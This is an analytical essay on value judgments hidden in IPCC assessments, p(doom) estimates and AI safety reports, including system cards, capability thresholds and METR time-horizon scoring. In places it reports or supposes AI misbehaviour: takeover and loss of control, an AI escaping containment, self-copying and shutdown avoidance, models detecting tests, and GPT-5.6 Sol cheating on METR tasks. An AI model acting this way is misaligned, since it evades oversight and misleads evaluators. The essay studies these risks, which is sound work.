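The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown think that the IPCC's claim to neutrality is misleading. They accept that the IPCC can avoid telling governments which policy to adopt, but in Mahony's summary of their view, it still tells governments that something needs to be done and offers a range of options. A government that would rather accept the warming than pay to prevent it has reason to find that advice one-sided. The advice may well be right, but it depends on the judgment that the harm from warming is worth preventing.

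Brown and Havstad, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, add that the claim can do harm, because if people believe an advisory body's work is free of values, anyone who privately influences its values gains the authority of science. They compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it. The missing figures of 2014 illustrate the danger, since someone who read only the approved summary would not have known that a political dispute had shaped it.

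They also criticise the mapping proposal for assuming that scientists can defer value judgments to policymakers. Because of inductive risk, authors have to judge whether the evidence is good enough at many points long before a map exists, such as when they decide which studies to trust, which models to run and which side effects are well enough established to include. Ten such judgments with two reasonable answers each would produce 1,024 different maps, so somebody has to settle most of them before policymakers see anything.

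This is a good objection to the idea that mapping leaves every value judgment to the client, but a weaker one to mapping itself, because most of the 1,024 maps would probably rank the pathways in much the same order. Assessors can test which judgments change the order, show alternatives for those, and use published conventions for the rest. Brown and Havstad would go further and change how scientific inquiry and political decisions work, drawing on pragmatist and feminist ideas about equality and democracy.

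Climate scientists themselves tend to be more attached to neutrality. The philosopher Torbjørn Gundersen interviewed some of them and found broad support for keeping moral and political values out of the assessment of evidence, even among people who wanted their work to be useful to policymakers. Mahony, however, interviewed the creators of the burning embers diagram and found that their choices had mixed judgments about evidence, design and values, and that they had not always agreed with one another. These accounts are compatible, because people can sincerely hold an ideal that they can't fully meet. Interviews are also better evidence of what scientists think they should do than of what they do.

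### Disputes over the seventh assessment

In February 2025 governments met in Hangzhou to agree on outlines for the seventh assessment, and several used the rule to argue for removing subjects. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that Saudi Arabia and Algeria objected to "extensive policy prescriptive language" and wanted to delete every reference to evaluating policies. Germany also complained of prescriptive language, but its examples were the terms "equity" and "justice", which India welcomed. China argued that judging an individual country's policies depends on values and so isn't science. New Zealand replied that evaluating policies is part of science and that assessing them is not prescriptive.

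Both had a point, because "evaluation" covers two things. Whether a carbon tax cut a country's emissions by 5 per cent is an empirical question, even if it is hard to answer. Whether the tax was a success depends on what people wanted from it and what they were willing to give up. The IPCC could report the tax's effect on emissions and compare it with the country's own target, without adding a target of its own.

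The final outlines were compromises. The outline on cutting emissions refers to the "costs and benefits of mitigation options" instead of the "cost of inaction", which many countries had wanted. A reference to "lock-in", the way long-lived power stations commit a country to future emissions, became "changes and timescales". Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, warned that leaving out policies for individual sectors would be "a major step backwards in our 30-year history". The authors may still cover some of these subjects, since several delegates described the headings as only indicative. But a subject missing from the outline is easier to overlook than a sentence that governments delete in public.

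Governments also disagree about when to publish. The scientists who lead the working groups proposed finishing all three main reports in 2028, in time for the global stocktake, a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. At a meeting in Lima in October 2025, India called the stocktake "extraneous" to the IPCC, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports a warning from Russia's economy ministry that matching the two schedules could make assessments serve "a predetermined climate policy agenda". But AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes a letter from ministers of 35 countries that opposes "divorcing" UN climate policy from the IPCC's evidence.

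Russia is confusing relevance with prescription. Publishing a finding before a meeting doesn't tell governments what to decide, and a report that arrives afterwards is much less useful. India, Kenya and others make the better argument for delay, which is that researchers and officials in poorer countries need more time to publish studies and review drafts. Yet many of the poorest countries and small islands, which have even fewer staff, want the earlier date. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the Least Developed Countries group was disappointed when a sixth attempt to agree on the timetable failed in Addis Ababa in October 2026. In December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable again, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*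 (2026).

India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, also objects to the models behind the IPCC's scenarios, which he says neglect rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. This objection concerns a value choice missing from the scenarios, and publishing later would not by itself correct that. Modellers could run scenarios that divide future emissions among countries according to their past emissions, and publish them alongside the usual set.

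Approval carries less authority when fewer governments take part. The United States, which had provided 30 per cent of direct contributions to the IPCC over the panel's history, missed the Hangzhou session and left the organisation in January 2026. The session drew 124 member countries but overran by more than 30 hours, and many of the smallest delegations had to go home before the final decisions.

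During the 2026 review of the rules, one bureau member proposed requiring at least half of all members to be present for any approval. The IPCC has 195 members, so the minimum would be 98, and a session like the one in Hangzhou could no longer approve anything once 27 delegations had left. The rule would protect small countries from decisions made in their absence, but it would also let a group of governments stop a report by walking out. Another bureau member pointed out that the IPCC has no contingency plan for a session that fails to approve a summary. Governments are due to consider the first summary of the new cycle, for a special report on cities, in Singapore in March 2027.

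## Value judgments hidden in p(doom) and in definitions of existential catastrophe

An IPCC author who calls something "likely" has to specify what is likely, but people who discuss the dangers of AI often don't. They give a *p(doom)*, a personal probability that AI will cause an *existential catastrophe*, which roughly means an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of these dangers, lists public estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two people's estimates may therefore differ because they expect different outcomes from AI, or because they expect the same outcomes but disagree about which are bad enough to count.

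The list gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, that was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He also put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 per cent, and the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. By listing only one of these numbers, the compiler decided on Christiano's behalf which outcome counts as doom.

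### What each definition counts

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". The definition depends on a value judgment about what is "desirable". Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so the term would cover a future in which a contented society lasted a million years but never got far beyond today's technology.

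In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse with no recovery and a dystopia with no escape. Anyone who uses his definition has to judge which futures are good enough that losing them would be a catastrophe. Both Ord and Bostrom allow for successors who aren't human. Bostrom refers to intelligent life from Earth, and Ord asks readers to count any new kinds of moral agent that people create as part of humanity.

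Other researchers count only extinction as an existential catastrophe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, centres on extinction. Extinction is much easier to recognise than lost potential, but choosing it as the criterion is still a value judgment. Under this definition, permanent slavery for everyone would not be an existential catastrophe, but a painless end to humanity followed by a thriving civilisation of machines would be.

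Catastrophe can also be defined by a death toll. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of all people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, the Institute asked again in 2026 about AI killing a tenth of humanity. Demographers could count the deaths, but no observation could show that a tenth is the right threshold. With about 8.2 billion people alive, 800 million deaths would fall just short of it, and a worldwide tyranny that killed few people would not meet it either.

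AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording counts the loss of control as a harm even if nobody dies. Because of the word "similarly", each respondent must also decide which losses of control are as severe as extinction. If two respondents both expect a benevolent machine government, one who would be happy under it may leave that outcome out of their estimate while the other includes it.

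### One set of beliefs, five answers

The table shows how much p(doom) can depend on the definition of doom. It gives one invented person's beliefs about AI and, for each definition, the total probability of the outcomes that count as doom.

| Outcome | Probability | Extinction | Death toll above a tenth | Extinction or disempowerment | Lost potential, successors a success | Lost potential, successors not a success |
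|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing of value follows | 3% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyone dies and flourishing AI successors remain | 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| People live comfortably but without control | 8% | – | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A lasting human dictatorship | 4% | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| A billion people die and society recovers | 3% | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| None of these | 80% | – | – | – | – | – |
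| **p(doom)** | | **5%** | **8%** | **13%** | **15%** | **17%** |

The highest answer is more than three times the lowest, although the person's beliefs about AI never change. The five answers also depend on how the person reads each definition. The table leaves the dictatorship out of "disempowerment" because a human would still be in charge. Someone who thinks the other eight billion people have lost their power would include it and get 17 per cent instead of 13. Someone who thinks a comfortable life without control is a good future would subtract 8 percentage points from both answers for lost potential, leaving 7 and 9 per cent.

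Each column is a weighted sum, like the one for the Denver bullets:

p(doom) = d₁p₁ + d₂p₂ + … + dₙpₙ

Each p is an empirical parameter, the probability of an outcome. Each d is a value parameter that is 1 if the outcome counts as doom and 0 if it doesn't. In Denver the council could have given an effect any weight it liked, but p(doom) allows only 0 or 1, so the death of a billion people must count either as much as extinction or not at all.

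This can mislead a client who has to choose a policy. Suppose a government is considering moving all advanced AI work into a single state project. The invented person expects this to cut the chance of a comfortable loss of control from 8 to 4 per cent, raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 4 to 7 per cent, and leave the chances of the other catastrophes unchanged. The p(doom) for extinction would stay at 5 per cent, the figure for extinction or disempowerment would fall from 13 to 9, and both figures for lost potential would fall by 1 point. The project therefore looks harmless or helpful on every definition in the table. But a client who thinks a dictatorship is twice as bad as a comfortable loss of control should oppose it, because the 3 added points count as 6 against the 4 points saved. The project does more harm than good for anyone who thinks the dictatorship is more than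 a third worse (a switching value of 4/3).

### What surveys show about wording

Early surveys largely left respondents to define the catastrophe themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014 by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which asked about an "existential catastrophe". People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields answered around 20 per cent, and technical researchers around 7 per cent. A later survey of 44 people, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, asked almost entirely about lost potential: how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been. One commenter ranked its results about fourth highest among some 15 earlier estimates, but the wording may not explain this, since many respondents worked on AI risk.

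AI Impacts provides better evidence because it gave different wordings to different researchers in the same survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers from 2023:

| What AI Impacts asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

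The third wording is narrower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher. Yet the researchers who saw the third wording gave higher answers, perhaps because naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. This is a flaw in how people estimate probabilities, unrelated to their values.

All three wordings describe the same outcome, so they can't show how much the answers depend on counting disempowerment. Readers sometimes overlook disempowerment and treat the answers as estimates of extinction alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, calls the mean of 14.4 per cent an "extinction risk". The same mistake with the invented person's answers would give a 13 per cent chance of extinction, when that person's estimate is 5 per cent.

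AI Impacts also asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among long-run outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with extinction as the example of the worst. Respondents therefore decided for themselves whether disempowerment was extremely bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5 per cent for every 2023 version of the question except the one about losing control. In a discussion of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commenter suggested that seemingly conflicting answers to different versions could be consistent if some respondents think severe disempowerment would be good, but then noticed that the 100-year limit explained part of the difference. The published answers can't be used to separate the two explanations, because AI Impacts didn't ask about extinction and disempowerment separately.

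Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that questions framed this way promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The question does introduce that idea to respondents, but they can still give low answers. In 2023, the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general wording ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 per cent for the general wording, double the 2023 figure, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Because people like round numbers, a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group changes its mind. The mean is therefore probably the better guide to how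 much opinion moved. Across all three wordings, the mean was 18.2 per cent, and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were under-represented.

Changing the conditions stated in a question can also affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent from an audience at Harvard, who were asked an adapted version of the general question with a note that AI development would be "unimpeded". The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so the added word may explain only a little of the difference.

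Agreement on a number doesn't show that people agree on what it means. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than that of the surveyed researchers' answers. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments, since 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A reader who asks several chatbots for a second opinion may therefore get the survey's number again, without the part of its question about disempowerment.

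### Where the disagreement comes from

If values explained most of the disagreement, people who used the same definition should give similar answers. Domain experts and good general forecasters still disagreed widely after the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, so in April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical, for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

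The Institute defined an existential catastrophe in advance as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI would exist by then. Neither group changed its estimate much after weeks of discussion.

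The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point.

The study did not calculate how much of the disagreement came from values. It traced the disagreement mainly to what people expected in the long run and to broader differences in outlook, such as how fast the world can change and how much evidence a surprising claim needs. Its definition left little room to argue over what counts as doom, so values could hardly have entered there. They may have affected how much evidence people required, since that can depend on how bad it would be to be wrong (inductive risk). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk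 and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, reports that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, which points to another cause of disagreement that has little to do with values.

The two groups agreed much more when the Institute asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40, a difference of a factor of 1.3, compared with about 170 for their first answers. The Institute changed the date and the outcome together, so the result can't show which change mattered more, or that the dispute had been about definitions all along. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses the longer period. If that is the main reason, many sceptics think AI is dangerous but only in the distant future, and how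 much a distant danger matters is partly a question of values. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the project.

### Whose good future?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to definitions based on potential. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, name competing values and imprecise definitions among the problems that the study of existential risk has yet to deal with. In the 2024 version they argue that a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the field and defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value. That only makes sense, they think, to someone who accepts a set of ethical assumptions:

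- utilitarian ones, on which the aim is to produce as much welfare as possible
- transhumanist ones, which favour using technology to overcome human limits
- longtermist ones, which give great importance to the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

Cremer and Kemp say that most people don't share these assumptions, even though researchers who rely on them often speak of humanity as a whole. Cremer and Kemp also think the approach serves elites who are adding to the risk themselves.

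Suppose everyone on Earth votes to give up advanced AI and space travel forever, and their descendants live contentedly for a million years. Bostrom's definition would count this as permanent stagnation, even though the voters would consider it a success.

Bostrom and Ord had answered part of the objection before Cremer and Kemp made it. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people may not yet know what a good future would be, so they should keep the ability to find out and to steer towards it. Ord describes potential as the range of futures still open to humanity. He also argues that people owe it to earlier generations to continue what they began, which is not really a utilitarian idea. These replies show that a traditionalist and a transhumanist can both have reason to fear the loss of humanity's potential. They are less convincing for the imaginary vote, because the voters closed off some futures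 on purpose. Anyone who calls that a catastrophe values open options more than the voters did.

Those who define existential catastrophe by lost potential can point out that leaving potential out is also a value judgment. If only deaths counted, a permanent worldwide slave state would not be a catastrophe, and very few people would accept that. This seems right, and it suggests that nobody will find a neutral definition. But it doesn't justify combining the slave state and a contented society that falls short of its potential in one percentage.

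The dispute matters little for the first outcome in the table, because the death of everyone alive is bad on almost every moral view. That agreement applies much less to the comfortable loss of control, which contributes more to the invented person's p(doom) than any other outcome. It also doesn't settle how much freedom or money people should give up to make extinction less likely.

### A template for reporting

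In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and others responded with their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 per cent for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent for extinction, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

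These figures may not be the ranking from calm to alarmed that they appear to be. At a constant yearly risk, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would grow to about 54 per cent by 2100, so Hubinger and Irving could hold the same view. Williams's figure is conditional. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was as likely as not, and would cut the risk to 10 per cent, his overall estimate would be 40 per cent.

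Journalists can lose these details too. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's words correctly in the body, but the summary at the top changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which leaves only about four years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline turns this into an extinction warning, although people could lose control and survive.

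A forecaster could prevent most of this confusion by filling in a short form. The example continues with the invented person's beliefs.

| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An event that observers could recognise, with no overlap between outcomes | Fewer than 5,000 people are alive, and AI systems run an industrial economy |
| Date | A fixed end date | By the end of 2100 |
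| Conditions | What the forecast assumes, and how likely that is | No treaty limits the development of AI (70 per cent likely) |
| Probability | A separate figure for each outcome | 2 per cent |
| Basis | How the forecaster reached the figure, and how much confidence it deserves | Personal judgment without a model; low confidence |
| Valuation | Nothing, because the reader decides how bad the outcome is | |

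The line for the basis follows Rowe and Beard, who recommend that people who estimate existential risks rank the methods behind their probabilities and report how confident they are. The line serves the same purpose as a pedigree score.

The outcome in the form differs slightly from the one in the earlier table, which referred to "flourishing" successors. Both "flourishing" and "nothing of value follows" put a value judgment inside a forecast. The new wording describes what the machines would be doing, so readers can decide whether the machines' existence would have value. Readers who think that depends on whether the machines can feel could also ask the forecaster for the probability that they can.

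The Forecasting Research Institute already reports some dangers in nearly this way. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimate that if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The Institute uses a published index of democracy to decide what counts as authoritarian. The index reflects value judgments about what democracy requires, but anyone can look them up.

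The form should also cover good outcomes, because a client may accept some danger for a large benefit. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A p(doom) of 5 per cent could therefore come from one of these optimists or from someone who expects AI to change very little.

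Some outcomes will stay vague however carefully the forecaster words them. Nobody in 2100 could observe that a dictatorship was permanent, for example. Human control over AI is a matter of degree, since people might still vote, but for politicians who follow every suggestion from an AI system. The forecaster can choose a test, such as whether people could still switch the systems off, but another test might give a different probability, and nobody could prove that other test wrong.

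Causes are hard to separate as well. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people, some forecasters will blame the AI and others the terrorist. Kauk told the language models that causes can interact but still made them choose one, and they chose loss of control over AI in 88 per cent of their answers. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by describing the chain of events, such as "an AI system designs the virus and a person releases it", without deciding who or what was responsible.

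The form also can't show how a forecaster decided which arguments to take seriously. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on estimates of existential hazards, opens with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less important matters. Rudner's reasoning about inductive risk could lead to the opposite policy, because people who wait for very strong evidence of a fatal danger may wait too long. Reporting a probability, as Jeffrey proposed, doesn't avoid the choice between these policies, because a forecaster who follows Sagan may dismiss half the arguments for danger before writing down a number, and the client will see only the number.

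## Applying the methods to AI safety assessments

A p(doom) is usually one person's estimate, but governments and companies also rely on *AI safety assessments*, documents that evaluate the risks of AI systems to inform decision-makers. These range from a developer's report on a single model to international reviews of the research, and many contain claims that mix value judgments with empirical findings.

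### Two reports that disclaim policy advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reviewed what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people try to manage them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, which "does not make specific policy recommendations". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. Its 40 authors have a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC made familiar. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the UN panel.

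Both reports' writers had full discretion over the content. That protects their findings from deletions like those governments demanded of the IPCC in 2014. But it also means that no government with opposing interests checks the text line by line for value judgments, so readers have to do this themselves.

One test is whether someone could accept all the facts behind a passage and still reject it. If they couldn't, the passage is a finding. If they could, it is a conditional finding if it names the goal it depends on, and a recommendation if it doesn't.

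| Passage | Written by | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting can leave society vulnerable | Bengio and colleagues | Finding |
| "to realise their full potential, risks must be effectively managed" | Bengio and colleagues | Conditional finding |
| "Science cannot yet say with confidence whether" gains on single tasks will add up across the economy | UN panel | Finding |
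| Platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "are critical" | UN panel | Recommendation |
| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" | UN panel | Recommendation |
| AI agents, which act with little supervision, are a step change that "demands action" | UN panel | Recommendation |
| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | UN panel | Recommendation |
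| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | UN panel | Recommendation |

These are examples and not a random sample, so they can't show how often either report prescribes.

The UN panel begins its passage on platforms with something close to a finding. It lists the existing venues, from AI summits to standards bodies, and describes each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". To conclude "critical" from that description, a reader must also believe that every country should take part and that the talks should be continuous. A government that cares more about speed might prefer a small group of countries with advanced AI industries. The panel cites no research for either sentence about platforms, and a UN body has an obvious interest in the answer. It could have written, "If governments want a forum that meets continuously and includes every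 country, the existing ones fall short, and a UN platform could fill the gap."

The panel also steers readers by what it leaves out. It notes that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare, and would not protect adults. Both points are probably right, but an honest broker would also have said how a ban might protect children, especially since the same part of the report includes a mother's testimony about the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had confided in a chatbot.

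Elsewhere the panel keeps findings and values apart. Its economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and labour's share of income falls from about 60 per cent towards zero. The panel attributes this spread to different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work, and it leaves open who will receive the gains. It also reports a variance decomposition of one large survey, which found that most of the disagreement was within each scenario for AI progress. People who agreed on how fast AI would advance could still disagree about its effect on growth.

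A table in the UN report comes close to what an honest broker would produce. It compares closed and open models by how much control outsiders get and how well the developer can limit misuse, and readers can weigh the two for themselves. But one cell describes the developer's ability to limit misuse of a closed model as "Maximum but currently insufficient", a judgment that depends on how much misuse is tolerable.

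Bengio and colleagues are more careful about risk tolerance. They ask what level of risk is acceptable but don't answer, and they note that thresholds may differ between regions. Their most important value judgment is the choice of subject. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the new one concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They disclose the change and refer readers with broader concerns to the UN panel. Still, a minister who reads only the February report will learn much more about losing control of AI than about discrimination.

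Their definition of loss of control contains another value judgment, because it covers cases in which regaining control would be impossible or "extremely costly". They concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause such a case. If an AI system escaped and took $50 million and a month to contain, readers could agree on every detail and still disagree about whether that was "extremely costly".

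Both groups left some of the explicit recommendations to politicians, which makes them easy to recognise. In a signed foreword to the February report, India's IT minister wrote that gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation". A press release from the United Nations (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres urging leaders to act "without delay". It also quotes the panel's two co-chairs, whose remarks are harder to classify. Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This is true, but whether to require a guarantee is a value judgment. Maria Ressa called the risks "too high", which depends on how much risk is tolerable, and she didn't state that level. Readers could easily mistake her view for one of the panel's findings.

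### What "very low" means

Anthropic publishes a *system card* for each of its Claude models, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The cards include a verdict on misalignment, the risk that a model will act against the intentions of its developers or users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk" and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. It also describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

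A longer risk report from February 2026 describes the outcome behind such labels more clearly. In it, Anthropic considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might take "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", and calls this risk "very low but not negligible". The report doesn't cover people deliberately using the model to do harm, so a reader who worries mainly about terrorists would need a different assessment. Readers also need to know what counts as "catastrophic" and how large a contribution is "significant".

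The same label covers different levels of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, calls the risk "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The July card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, similarly puts the risk above that of models released before Mythos Preview. These qualifications are useful because they show that the risk has risen, but they don't show by how much. If "very low" meant anything below 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow a hundredfold, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, and keep the same label. The IPCC avoids this problem by giving "likely" a fixed meaning.

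Anthropic often judges a new model's safety by comparing it with an older model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, notes that the company wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The comparison saves work, but any mistake or value judgment in the older assessment carries over to the newer one.

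Bengio and colleagues report that some companies define their risk tolerance by *marginal risk*, meaning how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This baseline can hide a gradual increase. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10 per cent, every step would look small, but the total would grow to about 2.6 times its original level. The choice of baseline is a value judgment here, as it was in the Dutch Environmental Outlook.

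*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also argues that in places Anthropic's reassurance "outruns the evidence". Two of its reasons are that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and that the AI models Anthropic used as judges were very similar to the one they were judging. These are objections to the evidence, so they matter to readers regardless of how much risk they would accept.

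A reader whose risk tolerance differs from Anthropic's can still use the test results in a system card and rank models from its comparisons. But that reader can't tell from "very low" alone whether the risk is acceptable, because Anthropic set the level the phrase implies. Developers in the industry normally set this level themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

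### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI sorts its models by their capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must halt development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

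This is much clearer than "very low", because people could count the deaths and the dollars. But the threshold concerns what a model could do, not how likely anyone is to use it that way. OpenAI applies its own tolerance for risk later, when it decides which safeguards are good enough. A client who accepts less risk than OpenAI does can use the finding that a model has High capability and still demand stronger safeguards.

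AI companies use "high" differently when they rate a model's risk. In the 2025 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, a "high" rating led to further review and safeguards at Microsoft, but Meta would not release a model with that rating and the Korean company Naver would not deploy one. Microsoft and Meta may have set "high" at different levels of danger, so their responses don't necessarily show that Meta was more cautious. Interpreting a "high" rating requires knowing how the company that assigned it defines the term.

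A clear advantage of thresholds is that a company can decide how to respond to a danger before it knows whether the danger exists. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before releasing them. They had chosen to require safeguards unless the danger could be ruled out, which was a cautious value judgment about which mistake would be worse.

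The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to write down and justify their criteria for accepting each systemic risk. The criteria must include a safety margin and should normally be set out as measurable tiers. Companies may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by those criteria. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025.

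The code requires companies to state how much risk they will accept but lets them choose the level. One company could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster and another only 1 in a million, and both would have met this requirement. The EU's AI Office could challenge either company's justification, but the code gives it no number to enforce. The code therefore leaves open who should set the threshold, a question Parliament settled for NICE by letting ministers set the threshold for medicines.

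### Three time horizons for one model

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a good example of how to report a disputed choice. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

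Cheating here means passing a test through an unintended shortcut. METR's estimate is lowest if such an attempt counts as a failure and highest if it counts as a success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The United Nations panel cites research finding that the length of tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the gap equals 18 to 32 months of progress.

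Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 8 hours. All three figures are above the limit, so the government can ignore the dispute about cheating. If the limit were 40 hours, the model would need the safeguards under two of the scoring rules but not the third.

Choosing a scoring rule is only partly a value judgment. Whether the model could have done the tasks without cheating is an empirical question, which METR could investigate by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tests. But the right rule also depends on what the client wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count cheating as failure, while someone worried that a model will get around its safeguards has reason to count a successful cheat as a sign of ability.

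METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the larger figures are weak regardless of any cheating.

### Rewriting a verdict for two tolerances

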